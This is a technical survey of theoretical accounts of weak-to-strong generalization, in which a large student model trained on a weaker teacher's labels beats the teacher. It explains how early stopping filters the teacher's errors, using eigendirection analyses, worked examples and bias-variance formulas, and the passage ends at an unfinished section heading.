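# Why weak-to-strong generalization depends on early stopping: the theoretical accounts

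## Training a strong student on a weak teacher's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model that learns only from a weaker model's answers becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call the weaker model the teacher and the stronger one the student. The effect is surprising because training pushes the student to match all the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, and a capable student should be able to do so. In some mathematical models of the effect, the student does match them all if training runs long enough, so it is more accurate than the teacher only when training stops early. In others, the student is more accurate even after fitting the teacher's labels as closely as it can.

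In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small language model as a stand-in for the human. A model at the level of GPT-2 learned a task from true labels and then labelled new examples, and the far larger GPT-4 learned the task from those labels. Across 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. On the harder task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues noted that it was not obvious why a student should outperform its teacher at all, and theorists have been trying to explain it since.

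### The two stages

In the first stage, the teacher trains on inputs paired with their true labels. It then predicts labels for inputs it has not trained on. These predictions are called weak labels, or pseudolabels. In the second stage, the student trains only on these new inputs and their weak labels. The experimenter uses true labels again only at the end, to score both models.

Much of the theory concerns regression, where a label is a number. Write f(x) for the true value at input x, T(x) for the teacher's prediction and S(x) for the student's. Three averages over the inputs then matter:

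- teacher error, L_TE = average of (T(x) − f(x))²
- student error, L_ST = average of (S(x) − f(x))²
- misfit = average of (S(x) − T(x))², the student's remaining error on the weak labels after training

The usual convention scales f so that the average of f(x)² is 1, so a model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of 1. Training reduces the student's disagreement with the teacher, but the experimenter wants to reduce L_ST.

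Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. In terms of errors it is

PGR = (L_TE − L_ST) / (L_TE − L_ceiling),

where L_ceiling is the error the student would have had after training on true labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 that it lost nothing by learning from weak labels. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, find this measure too coarse. With a ceiling error of zero, a student with error 0.05 under a teacher with error 0.5 has a PGR of 0.9, and so does a student with error 0.001 under a teacher with error 0.01. They therefore also ask how small L_ST can get for a given L_TE.

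To simplify the mathematics, Medvedev and colleagues assume population training for both the teacher and the student, meaning that each has an unlimited supply of fresh examples. This removes sampling error, so the teacher's only source of error is that its network has too few units to express f.

The other idealisation is gradient flow. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in discrete steps, each equal to the step size times the negative gradient of the loss. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, let the step size shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows to match. The weights then follow a smooth path, and training time t, the step size times the number of steps, becomes continuous. Early stopping means using the student at some finite t, before its loss on the weak labels has reached the minimum. L_ST(t) is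 the student's error at time t, and L_ST(∞) is its error after training to convergence.

### Why the student should copy the teacher

The case against weak-to-strong generalization is short.

1. Suppose that the student can represent the teacher exactly, so that some setting of its weights gives S(x) = T(x) for every x.
2. Suppose also that training minimizes the population loss on the weak labels, which is the average of (S(x) − T(x))². This cannot fall below zero, and the setting in step 1 achieves zero.
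3. An average squared difference of zero leaves no room for disagreement, except on inputs that have no chance of turning up. A student that reaches the minimum therefore gives the teacher's answer everywhere.
4. So L_ST equals L_TE, and the PGR is zero.

Extra capacity doesn't prevent this. It makes step 1 easier to satisfy, so a stronger student is, if anything, better at copying the teacher. Burns and colleagues give the argument for the case of infinite data.

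In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. They derive an approximate formula for the student's error over training time t, which agrees closely with their simulations. At time zero the student predicts zero everywhere and its error is 1. As t goes to infinity, its error converges to exactly the teacher's error, L_TE, so the student can beat its teacher only at some time in between. Medvedev and colleagues saw this in simulations with a student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256 units. The student's error was well below the teacher's at a good stopping time, but rose to the teacher's level with further training.

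*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives another example of a student copying its teacher, this one without calculus. The task is to classify documents as positive or negative. The teacher uses two rules, labeling a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The student gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. It can match the weak labels without error by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word, but it then only reproduces the teacher. When Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns sentences into vectors, the student improved on the rules.

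### What can prevent copying

Any theory in which the student wins has to break the argument somewhere.

Medvedev and colleagues, and later Oliveira and Paquette, limit the training time. Their student could represent the teacher and would eventually reproduce it, but they stop training before it does.

A second possibility is a limit on the functions available to the student. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) let the student minimize its loss on the weak labels completely. They assume that the student's functions form a convex set (the weighted average of any two available functions is also available) and that this set contains the true target, though it may not contain the teacher. They then prove that L_ST is at most L_TE minus the misfit, which here measures how much of the teacher the student cannot reproduce. If the student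 can reproduce the teacher perfectly, the misfit is zero and the bound guarantees no improvement over the teacher, which is consistent with the copying argument.

Lang and colleagues instead restrict the student's sensitivity to small changes in the input, so that it gives most neighbouring inputs the same answer. If the teacher mislabels an example but correctly labels many of its near neighbours, the student can reproduce the mistake only by getting many of those neighbours wrong too, which raises its training loss.

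The last limit is the finite number of weak labels. Many functions agree with the teacher on every training example but differ from it elsewhere, so the student can fit every label without copying the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze this case for linear regression. Their student belongs to the same model class as the teacher, follows the same training rule, and trains to full convergence with no penalty on its weights. With m weak labels, its solution must lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the space of weights. For some values of m, this subspace keeps more of the teacher's signal than of its noise, and the student outperforms the teacher. Once m reaches the number of weights, the labels generally determine the teacher's weights, and the student copies the teacher again.

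Theories can combine these limits or add others. For example, an explicit penalty on large weights changes the loss so that an exact copy of the teacher no longer minimizes it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping and better regularization among the mechanisms that work even for a student with no pretraining.

### Why stopping early works in ordinary regression

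Early stopping is much older than the weak-to-strong problem. Ali and colleagues trace it to applied mathematics in the 1970s. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) solved the case of a linear network trained on a fixed set of examples whose labels are the true values plus random noise. Part of the error on new inputs measures how far the weights are from the right ones, and it falls during training. Another part measures how much of the noise the weights have absorbed, and it grows from zero. The total typically falls to a minimum and then rises, and training past that minimum is called overtraining.

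Stopping early keeps the weights small because they start at or near zero and have little time to grow. Small weights cannot fit every random error in the labels. Gradient descent also learns most slowly in the directions where noise does the most damage. Statisticians more often restrain the weights with ridge regression, which adds to the loss a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

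Early stopping and ridge regression perform similarly. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow stopped at time t has an expected error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, for every t and any set of input features. Advani and Saxe computed an example in which the error at the best stopping time was within 3% of the error at the best ridge penalty. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions on the data, suitably stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, and on some problems it is better by a margin that grows with the sample size.

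Explicit regularization can remove the need for early stopping. In *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, Stark and Steinberger (2025) ran gradient descent on a loss with a well-chosen ridge penalty. The error no longer rose late in training but fell with every iteration, so stopping early could only increase it. In their setting, the best ridge estimator is optimal, and plain gradient descent never quite matches it except in trivial cases. This is compatible with the result of Wu and colleagues, because their constant-factor bound allows gradient descent to have a slightly higher error than ridge.

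Unlike the noise in ordinary regression, a weak teacher's errors do not average out over many examples. Regression noise is new for each example, and Advani and Saxe note that overtraining is impossible if the learner uses every example only once. But the teacher, as Lang and colleagues stress, is a fixed function of the input. It makes the same mistake whenever the same input comes up, so more examples only describe the mistake more precisely. A student can therefore overtrain even under population training, where an ordinary learner cannot.

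### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

Three claims about early stopping tend to run together in this literature:

- Early stopping helps if L_ST(t) < L_ST(∞) for some finite t, so that stopping there beats training to convergence.
- It is necessary, under given assumptions, if L_ST(∞) ≥ L_TE whenever they hold, so that no fully trained student beats its teacher.
- It is sufficient, under given assumptions, if they guarantee some t with L_ST(t) < L_TE.

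The copying argument explains the confusion. Where it applies, the fully trained student's loss, L_ST(∞), equals the teacher's, L_TE. A student must then stop early to beat its teacher, and beating the fully trained student is the same as beating the teacher. If something other than early stopping prevents copying, the fully trained student may do better or worse than its teacher, and each claim needs separate evidence.

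The claim that early stopping helps is the easiest of these to support. Burns and colleagues measured gains from it in language models, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) ends by advising against excessive training of the strong model. Neither implies that a student trained to the end must fail.

Medvedev and colleagues do make the stronger claim, calling early stopping "essential" in their setting, and the copying argument supports this for a very wide student with population training. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, attribute this to the population training. With a finite sample, early stopping is "not strictly required", and in their own networks a student that fits every weak label can do well or badly depending on the data. The student of Zeinalpour and Najafi is a cleaner counterexample, because it has no advantage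 over its teacher in capacity or training rule. It shows that early stopping is not necessary in general, though the claim still holds wherever the copying argument applies.

The claim that early stopping is sufficient is the weakest of the three. Medvedev and colleagues prove that in their setting the student's error, L_ST, is at least ¾ of the square of the teacher's error, L_TE, at every stopping time, so a student whose teacher has error 0.9 cannot get below about 0.61. Sometimes there is no gain at all, as when a teacher predicts four-fifths of the true value on every input. Under gradient flow from zero, with population training, the student moves up towards the teacher's predictions, so at any finite time it has learned an even smaller share of the truth and its error is higher than the teacher's. Stopping early helps only if the part of the teacher's predictions that the student has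 not yet learned is mostly error.

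## Early stopping as a filter on the teacher's errors

Medvedev and colleagues make the best argument that early stopping is essential. They study networks simple enough that an exact formula gives the student's predictions at every moment of training. According to this formula, the student learns some parts of the teacher's predictions many times faster than others. In the settings they study, the fast parts contain the target and the slow parts are only error, so a student that stops training at the right time has learned mostly the target.

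### Why a narrow teacher errs in many directions

The teacher and the student are random-feature networks of the same design. Each hidden unit computes σ(⟨u, x⟩), where x is the input, u is a random vector and σ is an activation function. The network predicts a weighted sum of these outputs, and training changes only the weights. Both networks draw their vectors from the same distribution, so the student is stronger only because it has more units. The theory treats the number of student units as infinite.

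The teacher has the best output weights for its few units, so all its remaining error comes from their small number. To see where this error lies, split every function of the input into standard components, much as one splits a sound into pure tones. These components are the eigendirections. The target, the teacher and the student each have one coefficient per eigendirection, written f_k, T_k and S_k for direction k. The eigendirections are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, so squared errors in different directions simply add up:

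L_TE = sum over k of (T_k − f_k)²

Suppose that the target has nonzero coefficients only in the first few directions. A random unit generally has a component in every direction, so when the teacher uses a unit to fit the target, it also adds components in directions where the correct coefficient is zero. A wide network has enough weights to make these unwanted components nearly cancel. A narrow one has too few, so its best prediction is a compromise that falls somewhat short in the target's directions and has small, wrong coefficients in many others.

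This is easiest to see in the simpler of the two models that Medvedev and colleagues study, a linear network. In this model σ leaves its input unchanged, so the network computes a linear function of x, with one coefficient per coordinate. A teacher with M units can only represent functions whose coefficient vectors lie in an M-dimensional subspace, and because its units are random, this subspace is tilted relative to the coordinate axes. Even if the target depends on the first coordinate alone, the closest function the teacher can represent depends a little on every coordinate.

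### The student at time t

The eigendirections come from the student's kernel, K(x, x′), which is the average over random units of σ(⟨u, x⟩) times σ(⟨u, x′⟩). The kernel measures how far a correction to the prediction at x′ also moves the prediction at x. Under gradient flow, an infinitely wide student with predictions S(x) at time t follows

dS(x)/dt = − average over x′ of K(x, x′) · (S(x′) − T(x′))

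Every input affects every other, so the equation is awkward as it stands. But if one multiplies the kernel by an eigendirection and averages over x′, the result is the same eigendirection times a constant, its eigenvalue λ_k. In terms of coefficients, the equation therefore falls apart into separate ones:

dS_k/dt = −λ_k (S_k − T_k)

In each direction, the student's distance from the teacher shrinks at a rate proportional to that distance. Training starts with all output weights at zero, so S_k(0) = 0, and the solution is

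S_k(t) = (1 − exp(−λ_k t)) · T_k

The student at time t is thus a copy of the teacher with each coefficient multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier reaches 0.63 at t = 1/λ_k and 0.99 at about t = 4.6/λ_k, so a direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long. Ali and colleagues show that ordinary least squares has the same multiplier, and they trace the description of early stopping as a "spectral filter" back to 2007. Here the filter acts on the teacher's fixed mistakes instead of random noise.

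Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, rearrange this into a form that shows what stopping trades off. In each direction,

student's error = (1 − exp(−λ_k t)) · (T_k − f_k) − exp(−λ_k t) · f_k

The first term is the teacher's error after filtering, which grows with training. The second is the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, which shrinks. Training only adds error where the target's coefficient is zero, because the second term is then zero. The student has to train for a while to become accurate where the coefficient is large. Li and Cai prove a general version of the identity for every student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, including students trained with a ridge penalty.

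Training must run long enough to learn the target but stop before the student learns much of the teacher's error, and a large enough gap between eigenvalues makes both possible. Suppose every direction the target uses has an eigenvalue of at least λ_fast, and most of the teacher's error lies in directions with eigenvalues of at most λ_slow. If λ_slow is much smaller than λ_fast, there are times t well above 1/λ_fast and well below 1/λ_slow. At such a time, the multiplier is close to 1 on the target and close to 0 on most of the error. Oliveira and Paquette call this a spectral cutoff and work out how wide the range of useful times is.

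A random teacher tends to make its errors in directions that the student learns slowly. The eigenvalue λ_k sets how fast the student learns direction k, and it also equals the average squared component of a random unit along that direction. The teacher's units therefore have their largest components along the directions that the student learns fastest, and the teacher fits those directions best. In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, a teacher with m units can represent roughly the m directions with the largest eigenvalues. Its remaining error concentrates near the edge of that range, so a wider teacher's errors lie in directions that the student learns more slowly.

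### A two-direction example

An example with two directions shows the whole effect. The target is (1, 0), where the numbers are the coefficients in the first and second directions. The teacher has a single unit with components (3, 1), so with weight w it predicts (3w, w) and its error is (1 − 3w)² + w². The error is smallest at w = 0.3, where the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.3) and its error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A weight of ⅓ would get the first coefficient right, but it would raise the second to ⅓ and the total error to about 0.11.

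Give the first direction an eigenvalue of 1 and the second an eigenvalue of 0.01. The student then develops as follows.

| Training time t | Student's coefficients | Misfit to the teacher | Student error, L_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | (0.894, 0.015) | 0.081 | 0.0115 |
| 50 | (0.900, 0.118) | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 500 | (0.900, 0.298) | 0.000004 | 0.099 |
| Limit | (0.9, 0.3) | 0 | 0.10 |

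At t = 1 the student is still worse than its teacher, with an error of 0.19. It overtakes the teacher at about t = 1.4, reaches its lowest error, 0.0106, a little after t = 7, and then slowly loses its advantage. Its misfit to the teacher falls throughout, so the training loss doesn't show when the student's error starts to rise. By t = 5 the student has learned over 99% of the teacher's correct signal about the target but only 5% of the teacher's mistake in the second direction.

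The student's first coefficient rises from 0 towards the teacher's 0.9 but cannot pass it, so the teacher's shortfall of 0.1 in that direction remains at every stopping time and contributes 0.01 to the error. Early stopping removes only the error in the second direction.

The larger the gap between the eigenvalues, the more of that error the student can avoid. If both eigenvalues were 1, the student would be a scaled-down copy of the teacher throughout training, and its error would never fall below 0.10. Stopping at the best time gives an error of 0.075 when the second eigenvalue is 0.5, 0.023 when it is 0.1, and 0.011 when it is 0.01, as above. A modest gap therefore helps, but the student needs a large one to avoid nearly all of the error in the second direction.

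### How large the gain can be

Medvedev and colleagues turn this mechanism into a general bound. It holds for any optimally trained teacher with a fixed set of units, random or not, provided that the target lies in the student's leading eigendirections and that the teacher's units can match it there. The first S eigendirections are fast, where S is large enough to cover the target, and the rest are slow. The bound depends on κ, the teacher–student feature alignment, which lies between 0 and 1. Each weighted sum of the teacher's units has some share of its average square in the fast directions, and κ is the smallest such share, excluding weightings whose fast components cancel out.

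In the example, the only unit has components (3, 1), so κ = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. This is also the share of the teacher's error that lies in the slow direction, 0.09 out of 0.10. Medvedev and colleagues prove that at least a share κ of an optimally trained teacher's error always lies in the slow directions. A teacher whose units lie mostly in the fast directions can fit the target closely, so its remaining error is mainly the unwanted slow components that came with its units.

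With λ_fast now the smallest eigenvalue among the target's directions and λ_slow the largest among the slow ones, the bound on the student's error at time t is

L_ST(t) ≤ [1 − κ(1 − (λ_slow t)²)] · L_TE + exp(−λ_fast t) / (2 − exp(−λ_fast t))

The last term covers the part of the target that the student has not learned. If the gap is large, some t makes both that term and λ_slow t small, leaving about (1 − κ) · L_TE. In the example at t = 5, the bound is 0.0136 and the true error is 0.0115. At t = 100, the bound is 0.10, no better than the teacher's error, though the student's true error is only 0.046. So the bound is tight near good stopping times but too loose at later ones to show that the student still outperforms the teacher.

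Filtering removes a larger proportion of the error when the teacher is already good, and only a little when the teacher is poorly aligned. A teacher whose unit has components (1, 1) would predict (0.5, 0.5), with error 0.5 and κ = 0.5. Perfect filtering would reduce that error to 0.25. A teacher whose unit has components (1, 3) would predict (0.1, 0.3), with error 0.9 and κ = 0.1, and filtering could only reduce that error to 0.81.

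That pattern explains why the gain appears in the theorems as a power of the teacher's error. When the target lies along a single eigendirection, an optimally trained teacher with error L has a coefficient of exactly 1 − L in that direction. Its squared error there is L², and the remaining L − L² lies in other directions. A perfect filter removes the error in those other directions and leaves L², or 0.01 in the example.

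Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student can come close to this for linear networks. The inputs are Gaussian, and the variances of their coordinates serve as the eigenvalues. The first k coordinates, which contain the target, have variance 1, and the other d − k, the slow coordinates, have variance (d − k)^(−2/3). The teacher has (d − k)^(2/3) units. With k = 1 and 1,000 slow coordinates, for example, the slow variance is 0.01, the teacher has 100 units, and its error is a little under 0.1. This is close to the two-direction example, except that the mistake is spread thinly over 1,000 directions. If the student stops after a time proportional to the logarithm of the teacher's width, L_ST is at most of order L_TE², ignoring logarithmic factors and treating k as fixed. The proof shows that 1 − κ shrinks about as fast as the teacher's error, so (1 − κ) · L_TE scales roughly as L_TE². The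 proof needs no unproved assumption, but Medvedev and colleagues chose the variances to create the gap.

Their second model is more natural because its eigenvalues follow from the shape of the activation function instead of being chosen. The activation is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and the inputs and the random vectors are both uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. The eigendirections are spherical harmonics, polynomials that are the sphere's equivalent of sine waves on a circle. The student learns low degrees first. Oliveira and Paquette give the eigenvalue for a fixed degree k as being of order d^(−k−1), so the gaps between degrees are large in high dimensions. ReLU units have no components of odd degree above 1, so the target can only be a linear function plus an even polynomial.

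For such targets, Medvedev and colleagues prove that a student stopped at a suitable time has a smaller error than its teacher by a factor of about √M, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of teacher units. So as the teacher gets wider, the ratio L_ST/L_TE goes to zero and the PGR goes to 1. This part of the result is unconditional, but the teacher must be very wide, with at least on the order of d^(2k) units for a target of degree k.

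Expressing the gain as a power of L_TE also requires knowing that the teacher's error does not shrink too quickly as M grows, because the √M bound is relative to that error. To show this, Medvedev and colleagues assume Gaussian universality, meaning that the networks' expected errors would stay the same if Gaussian variables of matching variance replaced the eigendirections. Under this assumption, and for d above 200, the teacher's error falls no faster than about 1/M^1.02. A factor of 1/√M is then at most about L_TE^0.49, so L_ST is of order L_TE^1.49 or smaller. The assumption has held up in several numerical tests by other researchers, but it has not been proved for these networks.

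Medvedev and colleagues expected the exponent of 1.49 to be too low, and later work by Oliveira and Paquette supports them. Oliveira and Paquette obtain an exponent of 2 for ReLU networks when the target is a single spherical harmonic that the teacher is wide enough to learn. They let the input dimension grow with the teacher's width, whereas Medvedev and colleagues hold the dimension fixed. Both results are conditional on Gaussian universality.

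### What the simulations found

Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks with 16,384 student units and 16 to 256 teacher units, using a linear target and 32-dimensional inputs. For each teacher, they recorded the student's error at the best stopping time, averaged over five random seeds. They then fitted a power law across teachers, L_ST ≈ 1.18 · L_TE^1.85, where L_ST is the student's error and L_TE is the teacher's. By this fit, a teacher with error 0.2 would have a student with error of about 0.06, but training past the best stopping time erased the student's gain.

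These teachers are much narrower than the theorem requires, since even d² is 1,024 here, so the effect evidently does not depend on the extreme widths in the proof. But a line fitted to five teacher widths is weak evidence about what happens as the teacher's error goes to zero, and the fitted exponent changed with the input dimension, from 1.55 in 16 dimensions to 1.90 in 64. Medvedev and colleagues suspect that their student was too narrow in the 16-dimensional case. When they halved the student's width to 8,192, the results changed most where the teacher's error was smallest, which suggests that a wider student would have done better there. These results are compatible with an exponent of 2 for ReLU networks.

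For the linear model they fitted an exponent of 2.03, using teachers of 128 to 4,096 units. The ratio of L_ST to L_TE² settled near 1 as the teachers got wider, whether the target used 1, 10 or 100 coordinates. This matches the theory more cleanly than the ReLU runs do, but it is a less demanding test because they did not train a student. They computed the predictions of an infinitely wide one from the formula for S_k(t). The experiment therefore confirms where random teachers' errors lie and how much the filter removes, while the ReLU runs also check that a large but finite student behaves as the formula predicts.

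### The conditions behind the argument

Early stopping filters out the teacher's errors only if the target lies in fast directions. Suppose the target in the two-direction example were (0, 1), with the same unit and eigenvalues. The best teacher would be (0.3, 0.1), with error 0.9. The student would learn the teacher's mistake first and the truth a hundred times more slowly. At t = 5 its error would be 1.08, worse than predicting zero, and it would then approach 0.9 only from above, so early stopping could only do harm.

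*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real tasks satisfy this condition, using linear output layers trained on the frozen features of pretrained vision models. In the first test, a small image network estimated people's ages, and a student built on the larger CLIP model learned from those estimates. The student's weights concentrated in a few leading directions. The second test counted how many leading directions each of five pretrained models needed to retain 90% of its performance. The better models needed fewer, and they also recovered more of the performance gap when trained by a weak teacher. This fits the filter account, but the five models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that the concentration caused the gain. The first test is also indirect, because a student's weights reflect its teacher's labels as well as the truth.

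Much of the teacher's error also has to lie in slow directions, and teachers with the same total error can differ in how much does. A teacher of (0.7, 0.1) for the original target of (1, 0) again has an error of 0.10, but 0.09 of that is in the fast direction, so the student's error can't fall below 0.09 at any stopping time. Li and Cai make the same point with a student that can represent only some directions and ignores the rest. In their example, two sets of teachers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

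Optimal training of the teacher rules out cases like (0.7, 0.1), because scaling that teacher up by 40% would cut its error to 0.02. Medvedev and colleagues rely on the assumption of optimal training to prove that a share κ of the error is slow. This is not guaranteed for a teacher that stopped training too soon.

The teacher's errors can also come from its training data rather than a lack of units. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, the teacher can represent the target but errs because it trained on a limited number of noisy labels. The student sees each weakly labelled example once. Wu and colleagues prove a bound in which the teacher's error passes in full to the student in the directions the student has learned, and is strongly damped in the rest. For a 100-dimensional linear problem, their computed error curves reached a minimum partway through training, and stopping there mattered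 most when the target used few directions. Medvedev and colleagues studied a different source of error and a different training procedure, so the filter does not depend on the details of random-feature networks.

Finally, training has to start from zero. With another starting point, the formula becomes

S_k(t) = T_k + exp(−λ_k t) · (S_k(0) − T_k)

and in slow directions an early-stopped student keeps its initial coefficient. Zero works well because it is the correct coefficient in every direction that the target doesn't use. If the student in the example started at (0, 0.5), its second coefficient would fall slowly from 0.5 to 0.3, and its error would stay above 0.10 at all times. A student that started at (1, 0) would already be perfect, and training on weak labels could only make it worse.

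Medvedev and colleagues analyze a student that uses pretrained features but trains a new output layer from zero. They distinguish it from a student that fine-tunes an existing output layer, which may start with information about the task that its teacher lacks. In that case, the student's improvement over the teacher can be arbitrarily large for reasons unrelated to filtering the teacher's errors.

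Even where all these conditions hold, the student needs some filter, but not necessarily early stopping. A ridge penalty of strength λ multiplies each coefficient by λ_k/(λ_k + λ), which also shrinks fast directions less than slow ones. In the two-direction example, a fully trained student with the best penalty has an error of about 0.021. This is twice the 0.0106 at the best stopping time, because the ridge multiplier separates fast from slow directions less sharply, but it is still far below the teacher's 0.10. A limited number of weak labels can also filter errors, as it does for Zeinalpour and Najafi's fully trained students. The student of Medvedev and colleagues has neither of these filters, so only training time separates the target from the errors.

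## How long to train: the range of useful stopping times

In the two-direction example, the student's error is less than half of its teacher's at every stopping time from t = 2 to t = 100. That range is wide because the target has one component and the teacher's mistake has another, which the student learns much more slowly. A realistic target has many components that the student learns at different speeds, but training stops for all of them at the same time. Oliveira and Paquette work out the range of useful stopping times for the ReLU networks of the last section, with inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, as d grows.

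### Degree, capacity and stopping time

The eigendirections of these networks are the spherical harmonics, which become more complex as their degree increases. A harmonic of degree 1 is a linear function, such as the first coordinate. Degree 2 includes products of two coordinates, and degree 4 includes products of four. In d dimensions, the number of harmonics of degree k grows roughly as d^k. In 100 dimensions there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and about 4.4 million of degree 4.

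All harmonics of degree k share one eigenvalue, λ_k, of order d^(−k−1), so the student needs about d² times as long for degree 4 as for degree 2. Three exponents describe a training run:

- α is the teacher's capacity. The teacher has m = d^α units.
- k₀ is the degree of the target, or its highest degree if it has several.
- γ is the stopping degree. The student trains for a time of order d^(γ+1) · log d, which is long enough to learn the teacher's components up to degree γ but not those of the next degree. The logarithm gives the unlearned remainder time to shrink below the teacher's error.

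The teacher's capacity is limited to degree α. For example, a teacher with d³ units can learn a target of degree 2 but not one of degree 4. The stopping degree γ must be a degree that ReLU units contain: 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

### Bias falls while variance rises

The teacher's error depends on which random units it happens to have. In high dimensions, nearly every draw gives almost the same error, and a deterministic equivalent is a formula for that common value. It contains the eigenvalues, the target and the number of units, but no random features. For the teacher, the formula starts from a number ν that solves

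sum over degrees k of N_k · λ_k/(λ_k + ν) = m,

where N_k is the number of harmonics of degree k. The fraction is close to 1 when λ_k is far above ν and close to 0 when it is far below. The sum therefore roughly counts the eigenvalues above ν, and ν is the eigenvalue at the edge of the teacher's capacity. For a target of a single degree k₀,

L_TE = ν/(λ + ν),

where λ is the eigenvalue of degree k₀. Since ν is of order d^(−α−1), the teacher's error is of order d^(−(α−k₀)) when α is above k₀. Otherwise it stays of order 1.

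To analyze the student, imagine many teachers of the same width, each with its own random units and its own student. At time t, the squared bias is the squared distance between the students' average prediction and the target. The variance is the average squared distance between a student's prediction and that average. The two always add up to the average student error. For a target of one degree, Oliveira and Paquette's formulas reduce to

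squared bias = [L_TE + (1 − L_TE) · exp(−λt)]²

variance = L_TE · (1 − L_TE) · H(t)

H(t) rises from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the teachers' random error the students have copied.

The two-direction example fits these formulas exactly if a coin flip decides the sign of the teacher's mistake. Half of the teachers then predict (0.9, 0.3) and the other half predict (0.9, −0.3), while the target is still (1, 0). The average teacher is (0.9, 0), so the shortfall of 0.1 is bias and the mistake of 0.3 is variance.

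| Training time t | Squared bias | Variance | Student error, L_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.00001 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.01125 | 0.0002 | 0.0115 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0139 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0888 | 0.099 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the limit, the squared bias is L_TE² and the variance is L_TE · (1 − L_TE). They sum to L_TE, the teacher's error, which is consistent with the copying argument. The squared bias never falls below L_TE², so the student's error can't either.

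The student's error dips below the teacher's only if the bias finishes most of its fall before the variance has risen much. Oliveira and Paquette describe the best stopping time as the one at which bias and variance are equal, but this is only a rough guide. In the example, the two are equal at about t = 41, where the student's error is 0.02, nearly twice its minimum.

For ReLU networks, the delay comes from where the teacher's random error lies. Only a share of order d^(−2(α−k)) of this error lies in each degree k < α, and nearly all the rest lies at or beyond the capacity edge.

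Oliveira and Paquette checked the formulas against randomly drawn teachers with d³ units and a target of degree 2. At the recommended stopping time, the predicted error was 15% below the simulated average in 8 dimensions, 4% below in 16 and 1% below in 28. The students' errors varied little between teachers before that time and varied more afterwards, as expected if late training copies each teacher's own random mistakes. The simulations used the exact formula for an infinitely wide student, so they test the averaging over teachers but not the behavior of a finite student.

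### From stopping too early to copying the teacher

These two terms give the student's error at every stopping degree. If the target's degree k₀ is at or above the teacher's capacity α, both models have errors of order 1 no matter when the student stops. The stopping time can therefore change the order of the student's error only when the teacher can learn the target, which requires α > k₀.

A student that stops at a degree γ below k₀ has learned almost none of the target, so its squared bias is still close to 1. It does far worse than its teacher, whose error tends to zero as d grows. Once γ reaches k₀, the squared bias has fallen to its minimum of L_TE², and the variance determines how much longer the student can train. Ignoring logarithms, a student that stops at a degree γ below α has copied a share d^(−2(α−γ)) of the random error, so its variance is of order L_TE · d^(−2(α−γ)).

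The variance stays below the floor until γ passes (α + k₀)/2, halfway between the target's degree and the capacity edge. Up to that point the improvement is quadratic, meaning that L_ST is of order L_TE². Beyond it the variance dominates, and L_ST is of order L_TE^ρ with

ρ = (3α − k₀ − 2γ)/(α − k₀),

which falls from 2 at the halfway point to 1 at the edge. From γ = α onwards, the student's error is of the same order as the teacher's.

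An example with a degree-2 target and a teacher with d⁵ units illustrates the whole sequence. The teacher's error is of order d^−3, and the halfway point is 3.5. The entries below are orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Stopping degree γ | Training time | Squared bias | Variance | Student error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | 1 | d^−11 | 1 | Too early |
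| 2 | d³ | d^−6 | d^−9 | d^−6 | Quadratic improvement |
| 4 | d⁵ | d^−6 | d^−5 | d^−5 | Weaker improvement, ρ = 5/3 |
| 6 | d⁷ | d^−6 | d^−3 | d^−3 | Copying |

Oliveira and Paquette count a gain as weak-to-strong generalization only if it grows as a power of d, but a student in the copying phase can still be better than its teacher by a constant factor. In the simulated case with a degree-2 target and d³ units, degree 4 is the first degree beyond the edge. The formulas imply that, in high dimensions, a student stopped at γ = 4 has about 59% of its teacher's error, because it has copied the random error in degree 4 but not yet that in degree 6 and above. The gain disappears entirely only at infinite time.

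### The guaranteed range

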